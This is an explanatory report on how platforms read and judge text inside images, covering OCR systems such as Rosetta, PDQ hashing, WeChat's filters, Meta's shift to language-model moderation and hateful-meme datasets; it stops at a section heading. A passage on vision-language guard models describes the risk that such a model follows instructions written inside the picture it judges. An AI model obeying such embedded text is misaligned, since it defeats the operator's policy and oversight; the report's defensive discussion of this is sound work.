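# What social media moderation of text in images shows about safeguards for multimodal AI models

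## What is text-in-image content, and why is it hard to filter?

Text-in-image content is words that are part of a picture's pixels, such as the caption on a meme, the sentences in a screenshot of a chat, or the lettering on a photographed sign. People read these words as easily as typed ones, but a computer stores them as coloured dots, like the rest of the picture. A program that searches posts for banned phrases therefore has no characters to search. Social media platforms have worked on this problem for years. *Improving Rotated Text Detection with Rotation Region Proposal Networks*, by Facebook engineers Huang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2018), described a growing problem of bad actors laying hate speech and misinformation over images as text.

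Companies that offer AI models now have the same problem. Many of their models accept pictures from users, and some produce pictures with legible writing in them, so the companies check both inputs and outputs. How much they can learn from the platforms depends on how similar the two filtering tasks are.

### The forms it takes

The best-known form of text-in-image content is the captioned meme, a photograph or drawing with a line of text above, below or across it. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest and examined 100 by hand. Besides captioned memes, they found screenshots, often of conversations, and images containing only text on a plain background. They then trained a model to sort the memes by form, and it classified 77.3% as captioned memes, 15.3% as text-only and 7.4% as screenshots.

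Those shares are rough. The researchers found their memes by searching Pinterest for phrases such as "offensive memes" and "funny memes", which favours images that people label as memes. Their sorting model also made mistakes, labelling 3% of a comparison set that held only captioned memes as screenshots. Still, other counts suggest that the plainer forms are common. *More than Memes* (2024) reports that 18% of the meme clusters Theisen and colleagues produced in 2021 fell under the heading "Tweet or Text". *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of misinformation in images and other media, found that about 80% of the misinformation-related images contained text, and that this share changed little over the years.

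Screenshots deserve more attention than their share of Pinterest memes suggests, because people take them for such different reasons. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) lists moving a post from one platform to another, keeping evidence of a post that its author later deletes, making a joke, adding commentary, and denying the original post engagement. When a post moves between platforms this way, text that the first platform could search becomes pixels on the second. Some people also share screenshots because they object to the words in them, so someone exposing a racist message may upload exactly the same file as someone who enjoys it.

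Another kind of text-in-image content appears in misinformation. Someone writes a false account of a genuine photograph on the image itself, so anyone who shares the picture also shares the claim without retyping it. *AMMeBa* calls these "self-contextualizing images".

### An older case: spam sent as pictures

Email providers faced this problem before social media platforms did. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their message in an attached image, which most email programs displayed automatically, and filling the body with unrelated text that misled the filters. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, counted the spam in their own mailboxes. The share with images rose from 4% between October 2004 and August 2005 to 25% between April and August 2006. Three researchers' mailboxes are a small sample, but a public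 archive of donated spam also showed a rise, from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006.

Their remedy was optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns text in a picture into machine-readable characters, which an ordinary text filter could then classify. To save computing time, they suggested running OCR only on emails that faster checks had left undecided, and storing the extracted text with a signature of the image so that identical copies would not need to be processed again. They had not yet seen spammers distort the lettering, but they expected that some would.

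The remedy suited spam because the picture carried the words without adding much to their meaning. Fumera and colleagues treated words in an image as serving the same purpose as words in the body of the email, which is nearly true for an advertisement but often untrue for a meme.

### The skunk

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives a mild example. The sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment by itself, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but printing the sentence on the photograph turns it into an insult.

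Replacing the skunk with roses makes the caption a compliment again. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a remark about an animal. These harmless near-copies, in which only the picture or only the words have changed, are called benign confounders. Kiela and colleagues included many of them in Hateful Memes, a dataset of 10,000 memes for testing detectors, to expose filters that rely on only words or only pictures. A filter that processes only words receives the same input from the skunk and roses versions, so it must classify both the same way and will get one wrong. A filter that processes only pictures fails in the same way on the two skunk captions. More training on words alone, or on pictures alone, cannot fix this.

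Unlike the skunk example, some of the memes Kiela and colleagues found were hateful in their text or image alone, and in almost all of those it was the text. They had already removed every meme containing a slur, because a slur is hateful without a picture. Real platforms also receive memes with slurs, so reading the text alone catches some share of real cases, but a dataset built to be difficult cannot show how large that share is.

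### Reading, seeing and judging

A filter for text-in-image content has to read the words, understand the picture, and judge the two together in context.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the regions of an image that contain text, then identifies the characters in them. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2019) describes the system Facebook built to do this for the images its users upload each day. Even ordinary OCR errors can make a later step fail, because that step may depend on the misread word. Tilted text can cause such errors, and Huang and colleagues extended Rosetta to handle it, partly because they expected adversaries to use it.

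Filters usually interpret the picture with a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it gives each new picture a score for a category such as "contains a skunk" or "contains nudity". The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags anything that scores above it. Classifiers can also score text, such as the words that OCR extracts, as hateful or not hateful.

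Judging text in an image takes knowledge that isn't in the file, such as the fact that skunks stink or that "you" is aimed at a person. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) describes these decisions as requiring "real-life context and common sense". They also require knowing the rule, which can draw fine distinctions. Under the definition that Kiela and colleagues used, an attack on a terrorist organisation is not hate speech, but equating that organisation with an ethnic group is. People find this hard too. A new group of trained annotators who labelled the test memes agreed with the official answers 84.7% of the time. The best of the 11 models that Kiela and colleagues tested as baselines for other researchers scored 64.7%, on a test where guessing gets 50%.

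A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, can attempt the whole task in one step. An operator can give it the meme and the written policy and ask whether the meme breaks the policy. Some AI companies use such a model as a guard model, a separate model that judges whether an AI system's input or output breaks a safety policy. Using one model for the whole task removes the hand-over from OCR to classifier, which used to introduce errors, but it also makes failures harder to diagnose. If the model allows the skunk meme, the operator can't tell from the verdict alone whether it misread the caption, misidentified the animal, or missed what the two mean together, and each of these errors needs a different fix.

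### Counting the mistakes

Most claims about filters rely on a few measures, and companies and researchers tend to quote different ones. Suppose a filter checks 100 posts, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless posts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The definitions here follow Google's machine-learning course for developers. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches (8 of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (8 of 17, or 47%). This filter catches most harmful items and flags few of the harmless ones, yet more than half of the items it flags are harmless.

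Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 89% here. A filter that flagged nothing would score 90%, so accuracy is a poor measure when harmful posts are rare.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). In the table, it is 0.59. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Kirk and colleagues ran a text-only hate detector on the same set of memes twice, first with the correct captions and then with captions extracted by OCR. F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.32, a drop of about a fifth due to OCR errors alone.

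All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it usually catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. Google's *Classification* describes it as the probability that the model scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model that reached 64.7% accuracy for Kiela and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.714 on the same test. The 100 posts above form 900 pairs of one harmful and one harmless post, and a model with that AUROC on these posts would rank about 643 of the pairs correctly.

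Half of the memes in that test are hateful, but hardly any posts on a platform are, so a larger share of the posts a filter flags there will be harmless. Platforms usually measure prevalence, or how common harmful content is, as a share of views. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content took 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Views are not the same as posts, but as a rough guide, if 20 in 10,000 posts were harmful, the filter from the table would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 998 harmless posts. Precision drops from 47% to under 2%, although recall and the false positive rate have not changed. To reach 91% precision with the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag only one or two of the 9,980 harmless posts.

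Meta reports a precision of about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company calculates such figures by sampling content it has acted against and having people label it again. The figures cover decisions by both staff and software on all kinds of content, so they give no separate number for memes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that, in an earlier quarter, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced. The two figures are compatible because precision is a share of the content Meta took action on, while the second figure is a share of everything people posted. Even if people had posted only 100 billion pieces of content, 0.1% of that would be 100 million.

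Neither figure gives recall, which a platform could compute only if it knew what it had missed. Meta claims in *How technology detects violations* (2023) that its technology finds over 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it, but this isn't recall either, because it leaves out violations that nobody found. The nearest substitute is to sample what people saw. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that estimates prevalence by drawing a random sample of views every day, weighted towards risky and widely seen content, and having a multimodal language model label it. A fall in prevalence may mean that the filter has improved or that fewer people posted harmful things.

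### Where the filters sit

A platform's filter checks posts that people share with others. Meta's software removes most violating posts automatically, often before anyone has seen them, and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Other users can report violating posts that the software misses, and people can appeal if it removes their harmless posts. Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it is keeping both reports and appeals as it gives more of the work to newer AI systems.

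An AI provider's input filter checks what a user sends to a model, and its output filter checks what the model produces before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes these filters for an image generator. A language model screens the request first. If the request passes, a multimodal model trained on OpenAI's policies checks all the text and images going into the generator, and later checks the finished image. Text can appear inside an image at either stage, in a picture the user uploads or in one the generator draws.

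The typed request gives the input filter some context that an image alone lacks. The filter can treat a request to explain the joke in a skunk meme differently from a request for ten more such memes about a named classmate. OpenAI's checks therefore include analyzing uploaded pictures together with their prompts to catch malicious edits.

The output check depends on having a finished picture to hold back, but with live video the user watches each frame as the model makes it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the video company Runway's design, which sends frames to a fast classifier during the stream and cuts the stream off if the classifier finds a problem. By then, the user may already have seen it. A last check covers the whole video before anyone can download or share it, since a frame that looks fine alone may not be fine in context.

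## How do platforms read and judge the text inside pictures?

If someone uploads the skunk meme to Facebook, the platform's software compares it with pictures the company has already judged, extracts the caption, and scores both the caption and the picture for signs of a violation. Human review, user reports and an appeal may follow. Some of these checks can run at the same time, so this order is partly a simplification.

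### Comparing the upload with known pictures

Platforms can save work by reusing their earlier judgments of the same meme. Facebook estimates that each piece of misinformation a fact-checker identifies may have thousands or millions of copies. Platforms therefore keep matching banks, which store fingerprints of pictures already judged to break the rules, and compare new uploads with these fingerprints.

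An ordinary file hash such as MD5 is a poor fingerprint for matching copies of a picture. It turns any file into a short string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so a copy saved at lower quality would no longer match. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an explainer from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a simplified example in which the picture is divided into 25 cells and each cell gets a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. A smaller copy has the same light and dark areas, so it gets nearly the same 25 digits.

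Facebook's version of this idea is PDQ, which it released for anyone to use (Davis and Rosen, 2019, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*). PDQ first averages small areas of the picture to get a coarse grid of brightness values. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 of these patterns (16 by 16) and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for the rest, which produces a 256-bit hash.

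The software compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if the distance is 31 or less, or about 12% of the bits, according to guidance reproduced in a code package on pkg.go.dev. Unrelated pictures should differ in roughly 128 positions, since half the bits in any hash are ones. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, and Meta recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less, because a nearly uniform picture has too few features to identify it. This is a problem for words on a plain background, a common form of text in images.

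A platform's response to a match depends on why the picture is in the bank. For instance, Facebook blocks copies of terrorist propaganda but puts warning labels on copies of misinformation.

### Same picture, different caption

A match suggests that two images come from the same source picture, but it is much weaker evidence about their captions. PDQ records broad patterns of light and dark, so a line of lettering may alter only a few of its bits. If Facebook's bank holds the insulting skunk meme, the harmless version captioned "skunks have a very particular smell" may well match it. A new photograph of a skunk with the insult printed on it would probably not match.

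People who build copy detectors mostly want them to ignore such edits. *A Self Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, 2022) counts two images as copies if they come from the same two-dimensional source, regardless of later edits. Meta's *Detecting manipulated images*, about a contest for such detectors, gives humorous text added to a cat photo as an example of a benign edit. Ignoring edits is right for finding a cropped copy of a terrorist's photograph, but in memes the edit is often the whole message. One wrong entry in the bank can also lead to many wrong removals, as it did when Meta's software removed copies of a harmless Colombian cartoon.

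An obvious remedy is to compare the words too. *PIXELMOD* (Paudel, Ling and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for misleading images on Twitter. In one example, a purely visual search for an image with the words "Fraud. The Biggest Disgrace In Our History" also returned a similar-looking image of Fox News projecting a win for Joe Biden. The system first searches for images with similar hashes, then runs OCR on the results and discards those whose text is too different.

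To tune it, they took 50 images and retrieved the 11,825 images that were at least loosely similar to them by two kinds of perceptual hash. They checked these by hand and found that 9,785 had the same picture as the original and similar words. They then measured how well different methods picked out those 9,785.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, distance up to 32 | 99.2% | 79.8% |
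| PDQ, distance up to 40 | 97.5% | 83.8% |
| PDQ, distance up to 90, plus text comparison | 99.0% | 97.9% |

At the strict threshold, PDQ matched few images with the wrong words in this sample, but it missed a fifth of the real copies. Comparing text let the researchers loosen the visual threshold and recover most of those copies without losing much precision. The recall figures are somewhat too high, because they leave out copies so heavily edited that neither hash retrieved them.

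In a larger set of tweets about the 2020 US election, the visual search found 50,439 matches for 959 misleading images. The text comparison removed about a fifth of them, leaving 40,244. In a hand-checked sample, many of the remaining wrong matches involved pictures dominated by a solid background, which perceptual hashes are known to handle poorly.

The text comparison is also much cruder than human reading. Paudel and colleagues split each text into overlapping runs of four characters and accept a match if the two texts share at least 5% of their runs. The two skunk captions would match because both contain the word "smell", which gives them 3 of 54 distinct runs in common, or 5.6%. The low threshold suits OCR output, which can have words in the wrong order, and it removes pictures with unrelated text. But a caption would also easily match a copy with the word "not" added.

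Facebook had adopted a similar check by 2020. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes SimSearchNet++, an image-matching system that can match cropped, blurred or screenshotted copies and uses OCR to verify matches between images with text. The company acknowledged that small changes in content can turn a truth into misinformation. It was also building systems to recognize the same claim in different words, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe".

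Reading the text in a picture takes longer than hashing the picture. In Paudel and colleagues' tests, hashing and indexing an image with PDQ took about 0.02 seconds, while their full method took 0.22, mostly for OCR. This was practical because they read only images that had already matched something. A platform that wants to find new harmful memes has to read far more images.

### Rosetta finds the words, then reads them

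By 2018, Facebook was using a system called Rosetta to read text in images. Its engineers reported that Rosetta extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day. A small classifier first estimates the chance that an image contains text. Rosetta then shrinks only the images that score above a threshold, to at most 800 pixels on the longer side, before processing them further.

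Facebook then detects words with a version of Faster R-CNN, a network design normally used to detect objects such as cars or dogs. A convolutional network scans the image with small pattern detectors and maps where features such as edges and strokes appear. Another part of the network uses this map to propose rectangles that might contain a word, each with a confidence score. The software removes overlapping proposals, classifies the remaining rectangles as text or not text, and adjusts their edges. Because words are wider than most objects, the engineers made the network try wider rectangles, in 35 combinations of size and shape.

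To make the system faster, Borisyuk and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional part with a lighter one, ShuffleNet, which ran about 4.6 times faster than the standard ResNet-50. They also cut the number of proposed rectangles from 1,000 to 100, which doubled the speed and reduced accuracy by an amount they considered acceptable.

Rosetta cuts out each rectangle, scales it to a height of 32 pixels and passes it to another convolutional network, which turns the picture of a word into characters. This network moves across the word from left to right and, at each narrow slice, gives a probability for every character and for a "blank", meaning that no new character belongs there. The number of slices depends on the width of the picture and is usually larger than the number of letters. The network might produce "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G" for the word LEARNING, with hyphens for blanks. Software merges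 repeated characters that have no blank between them, then deletes the blanks.

The blanks are what make double letters possible. "SMEL-L" becomes SMELL, but "SMELLL" becomes SMEL.

Training such a network is awkward because the people who label the pictures type in the word without marking which slice contains which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss gets around this. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. CTC adds up the probabilities of every sequence of characters and blanks that would collapse to the correct word. Take a picture of the word HI, cut into three slices, for which the network gives these probabilities:

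| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| I | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Five sequences collapse to HI. Multiplying the probabilities along each sequence gives 0.147 for HHI, 0.196 for HII, 0.147 for H-I, 0.056 for HI- and 0.042 for -HI. Their sum, 0.588, is the probability that the network assigns to the correct word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, about 0.53. Training can raise the probability of any of the five, so nobody has to mark where the H ends. Longer words have too many sequences to list, but a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing them. When the network is in use, Rosetta skips the sum and picks the most likely character at each slice, here H, I and I, which collapse to HI.

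Borisyuk and colleagues compared the CTC network with a simpler one that had a separate classifier for each letter position, up to 23 letters, so it couldn't read long web addresses. The CTC network has no such limit. It also needs no dictionary, which helps it read usernames and invented words. But it was harder to train, and at first it either failed to learn or learned too slowly to be useful. The engineers fixed this by starting with very short words and gradually moving to longer ones.

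Better training data improved accuracy more than the choice of network did. The baseline was the simpler network trained only on artificial examples. Adding examples labelled by people raised accuracy by 42%, switching to CTC raised it by 7%, and doing both raised it by 48%. These gains are relative to the baseline, so they do not show what share of words Rosetta read correctly.

The training data had to look like Facebook's own pictures. COCO-Text, a public collection of photographs with labelled text, had too few images with words laid over them, as in memes. So the engineers made around 400,000 training images by adding words to public Facebook pictures in many fonts, sizes and distortions.

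### Why Facebook kept the two steps apart

Facebook separately trained one network to find words in an image and another to read them, and could replace either without changing the other. It could also read all the words in an image in parallel and add support for another language without rebuilding the network that finds words. For Arabic, the engineers treated the script as if it ran from left to right, then reversed the output.

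Because detection and reading are separate steps, if the detector's rectangle cuts off the first letter of a word, the reading network never receives that letter. Borisyuk and colleagues prepared for this by randomly shifting the rectangles in the training data, which improved the results of the whole system by 1.5%. In about 37% of cases where detection went wrong, the reading network still recovered the word with only one wrong character. An error that small hardly matters for photo search, but it may be enough for a slur to get past a list of banned words.

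### From characters to a verdict

Rosetta stores the words and their positions in a Facebook database for use by other programs, which have included photo search and hate speech classifiers. To judge the skunk meme, the classifiers need the picture as well as the text.

Meta ranks posts for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how widely the post may spread and how likely it is to break the rules. A joke about one person's smell posted in a small group ranks low on severity and reach, so it might wait a long time.

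A report from another user can give the platform information that isn't in the file. If the target reports the meme, the platform learns that "you" is a real person who objects to it. An appeal can add facts in the poster's favor, such as that the meme is a joke between friends. Platforms can also reuse these decisions by adding removed pictures to a matching bank and training the next classifier on past rulings.

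### WeChat's filters look for banned words and banned pictures

WeChat, the Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent, uses some of the same parts for political censorship. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked out the design by sending test images and checking which ones arrived. Its paper *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) identified two filters on Moments, the feed where users share posts with friends. One uses OCR to find sensitive text, and the other looks for pictures similar to those on a blacklist, including some modified copies.

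WeChat's OCR filter converts a picture to shades of grey and merges neighbouring blobs of pixels into characters, as many standard OCR programs do. The visual filter has no machine-learning classifier that recognises what a picture shows, according to Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users*. It can find a version of a blacklisted photograph, but not a new photograph of the same event.

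Images in private chats are also hard to filter because people expect messages to arrive at once. Citizen Lab found that WeChat keeps an index of MD5 hashes of images that users have sent. WeChat can look up a hash almost instantly, but the lookup only recognises exact copies of files it has already analysed, so a new file may get through before the slower filters finish. In an earlier test, the researchers had seen little filtering in chats one day and much more the next. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) traced the inconsistency to this design and to how they had run the test.

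WeChat's two filters could block a picture if it contained a banned slogan or resembled a banned image. Neither would catch the skunk meme, because its caption and photograph are each harmless on their own. This gap hardly matters to a censor who already has a list of slogans and pictures to block, but hate speech rules are harder to reduce to such lists.

### Meta moves review to large language models

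In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" for more of its content enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools build on large language models. Meta's earlier systems covered around 80 languages. Meta says the new ones work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online and can keep up with slang, code words and the changing meanings of emoji.

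The two language figures use different units, so they don't show how many languages Meta added. They also don't show how well the systems work in each language. A model may transcribe a caption perfectly and still miss a local insult.

Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than existing methods. Staff then keep tracking its accuracy. In early tests, Meta's systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had found. Meta gave no comparable result for hateful memes. The nearest example is a fake sporting goods store, which one system detected from the combination of a genuine logo, suspiciously low prices and an odd web address. Like the skunk meme, the page could be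 recognized as harmful only by considering its parts together.

The new systems have already taken over a large share of the work that people did. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report from June, says they handle half of all requests for human review, and that Meta plans to raise this to 90% by the end of the year, but only for certain types of content. These requests are only the cases that matching banks and older classifiers passed on, so half of them is much less than half of all moderation decisions. Some coverage claimed more than these figures support, such as Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which concluded that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions.

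People still write the rules and make the decisions Meta considers highest-risk, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's promise of a human decision does not cover appeals over a single post. Meta says its new systems make fewer mistakes than people, but *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that staff dispute how well the systems work.

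The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. Training on past rulings is a sensible way to teach a model where a vague rule stops applying, but it also teaches the model any mistakes that reviewers made consistently. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human rulings to correct the model with, unless it reserves some cases for people to decide. According to heise, Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

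Meta has also started using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the filtering model and the measuring model both fail to detect a type of violating meme, it will get past the filter and also be missing from the prevalence figures.

### What changes when one model does the whole job

Meta's announcements do not include a technical design for the new systems, but the general way vision-language models handle memes is well known and differs a good deal from Rosetta's. A model divides the picture into small patches, converts each into a list of numbers, and processes these together with its written instructions, which can include the platform's policy.

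A vision-language model processes the words, their position and the rest of the picture together, so it keeps information that tends to get lost when OCR extracts text for a separate classifier. The text extracted from a cartoon with two speech bubbles may not show which character says what, and the words may be in the wrong order. A crossed-out slogan can come out as if the author endorsed it. Rosetta does record the position of each word, but a later program has to use that information. A vision-language model can still misread the words, their position or the rest of the picture.

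Rules are also easier to change when the model takes written instructions. An older classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so adding an exception means collecting new labels and retraining. With a model that takes instructions, the operator can add the exception to the policy and test the result the same day. The test is needed because the model may not fully follow the new wording, especially if it was trained on rulings made under the old wording.

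This arrangement creates a new risk that the model may follow instructions written in the picture. Rosetta only transcribes the text in a picture, whatever that text asks for. A language model is built to follow written instructions, and it receives both the policy and the picture's text as input. Its developers have to train it to obey the policy and only judge the picture.

Platforms have a reason to keep the older parts, which cost less to run than a large model. Rosetta ran on ordinary processors after its engineers reduced the precision of its arithmetic to save memory, and PDQ costs even less to run. Running a large model on every upload would mean paying repeatedly to judge copies of the same meme. A platform can use the matching bank to handle those copies and run the large model on pictures that are new or whose captions have changed.

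## What do the research datasets contain, and what do they leave out?

When Meta announced its new moderation systems, it gave no results for hateful memes, so outsiders have to judge detectors of this kind mostly by their scores on research datasets. These are collections of memes labelled by people and, lately, also by AI models. Researchers train a detector on one part of a collection and test it on another. The most widely used collection is Facebook's Hateful Memes. Facebook designed it to be difficult, in a way that also made it rather different from what people post.

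### How Facebook built Hateful Memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then cut these to about 46,000 by removing memes that were not in English, contained slurs, or broke other rules, such as those on nudity and calls to violence.

To avoid copyright problems, the annotators replaced each meme's original picture with a stock photograph from Getty Images that kept the meme's meaning, then used a custom tool to add the original words. If they found no suitable photograph, they dropped the meme. This probably removed memes that depend on one particular picture, such as a cartoon character or a still from a film. The tool also saved the exact wording, so a model tested on the dataset gets a perfect transcript and never has to read the words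 from the image.

Three annotators then rated each rebuilt meme as hateful, not hateful or unsure. The definition of hate followed Facebook's own policy. It covers direct or indirect attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability or immigration status. Attacks include violent or dehumanizing speech, claims that a group is inferior, calls to exclude a group, and mockery of hate crimes. Insulting an individual is allowed if the insult is unrelated to a protected characteristic. The skunk meme isn't hateful by that rule. Kiela and colleagues made it up as a polite illustration, and it is not in the dataset.

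For each hateful meme, annotators tried to make harmless versions, called benign confounders, by changing only the picture or only the words. This weakens the clues that a simple filter relies on. For example, "dishwasher", which some memes use to demean women, is among the most common words in the hateful memes, but also in the harmless versions with a new picture. A model that used only the words classified 59.2% of the test memes correctly, and two models that used only the picture got about 52%, barely better than guessing.

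The builders also chose the proportions of the test set, so that four in five hateful memes can be recognized only from the words and picture together. These memes make up 40% of the set, and memes in which the words or the picture is hateful alone make up 10%. Another 40% are confounders, and the last 10% are ordinary harmless memes.

The 84.7% accuracy of trained humans comes from separate annotators who labelled the test memes in ten batches. Accuracy was between 83% and 87% in every batch, so a few careless people can't explain the errors. The figure measures how often one trained person agrees with a verdict several people reached, and a model could in principle exceed it.

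### A shortcut through the confounders

One competition entry exceeded it without being better at judging memes. Zhong (2020), in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*, reported an accuracy of 86.8% in the contest that Facebook ran on a new set of test memes. He had noticed that each confounder shares its picture or its words with a hateful meme, so many memes fall into groups of three.

The skunk example has this structure. The insulting meme has the same photograph as the meme captioned "skunks have a very particular smell" and the same sentence as the meme with the roses, while the two harmless memes share nothing with each other. A program can therefore identify the hateful meme as the one that links the other two, without interpreting the picture or the words. Zhong grouped the pictures with a perceptual hash, the same kind of fingerprint that platforms use to find copies, and the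 captions by comparing their text. About 40% of the test memes belonged to such groups. On the development set, a smaller set for tuning models, the rule was right about 98% of the time.

Zhong used the rule to label test memes and added them to his training data. When two memes shared a picture or a caption, he labeled the one his model scored as more hateful "hateful" and the other "harmless". He credits these rules with raising both accuracy and AUROC by more than 13%.

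Zhong called his entry, with an AUROC of 0.923, the winning solution, and Kirk and colleagues repeated this. But Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) lists a top score of 0.8450, so his was not the official winner. Zhong wrote that the rules might not be practical in the real world. They compare memes with one another, so they require the whole test set at once. A model that judges each meme separately can't use them, so the shortcut does not discredit such models' scores on this dataset. It does show that beating the human score is weak evidence of understanding unless one knows how the model did it.

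### Seven datasets side by side

Other groups collected memes and tweets that people had actually posted. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* (Gomez, Gibert and colleagues, 2019) introduced MMHS150K, a set of 150,000 tweets with images. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19. MAMI covers misogyny, and PrideMM covers the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

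Two datasets from 2026 go beyond English. Xing, Chai and colleagues built M3 from memes and the posts around them on three platforms (*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, 2026). Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues collected Arabic memes (*AHA-MEMES*, 2026).

| Dataset | Source | Size | Language | Labels | Text in the picture | Surrounding post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes (2020) | Facebook memes rebuilt on stock photos | 10,000 | English | Hateful or not | Exact text supplied | No |
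| MMHS150K (2019) | Twitter | 150,000 | English | No attack, or one of five kinds of attack | Read with OCR | Yes |
| HarMeme (2021) | Mainly Google Images and Instagram | 3,544 | English | Harmless, partially harmful or very harmful; target | OCR text supplied | No |
| MAMI (2022) | Twitter, Reddit | 11,000 | English | Misogynous or not; four types | Supplied | No |
| PrideMM (2024) | Facebook, Twitter, Reddit | 5,063 | English | Hateful or not; target; stance; humour | Supplied | No |
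| M3 (2026) | 4chan, X, Weibo | 2,455 | Mostly English and Chinese, some Arabic | Hateful or normal; eight categories; reasons | OCR text included, but tested models read the picture themselves | Yes |
| AHA-Memes (2026) | Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, X | 5,000 | Arabic | Hateful or not; type of attack | OCR text supplied | No |

The datasets' labels also differ widely in meaning. HarMeme counts a meme as harmful if it damages a politician or a news company, but the labeling rules for Hateful Memes would allow it. A detector's answer for the same picture can therefore be right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

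### What the builders threw away

Gomez and colleagues discarded images that were mostly text, such as screenshots of other tweets, because they wanted every item to have a picture as well as words. This removed 23% of the tweets they had collected. Pramanick and colleagues rejected memes that had only text, had blurry or incomplete text, or mixed languages. They also rejected cartoons, which they considered hard for AI systems to analyse. For M3, Xing and colleagues dropped pictures with no text or more than 100 characters of it, and Kmainasi and colleagues dropped every meme in which their OCR software detected no text.

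These choices are sensible for studying how words and pictures combine, but they leave out long screenshots and lettering that software struggles to read. A detector can therefore do well on all of these datasets and still be nearly untested on both kinds of image. This gap matters most when people are trying to get past a filter, because they can choose how their text appears.

How researchers collect material also affects what a model learns. Every tweet in MMHS150K contains at least one of 51 terms that are common in hateful tweets, so a model trained on it has to learn when a slur is not an attack. Annotators for Hateful Memes were supposed to remove all slurs, and only about 2% of the attacks in its development set were labelled as using one, so a model trained on that dataset gets almost no practice with them.

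The share of hateful items also depends on how the dataset was collected. It is about 25% in MMHS150K, 37% in AHA-Memes and 54% in M3, far above the fraction of a percent that platforms tend to report for violating content. Kmainasi and colleagues raised the share by using a language model, Gemma-3-12B, to select memes likely to be hateful from a pool of 71,000 before people labelled any. This saved a lot of work, but the kinds of hate that Gemma tends to miss are probably rarer in the dataset than on the platforms.

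### Testing Facebook's models on Pinterest memes

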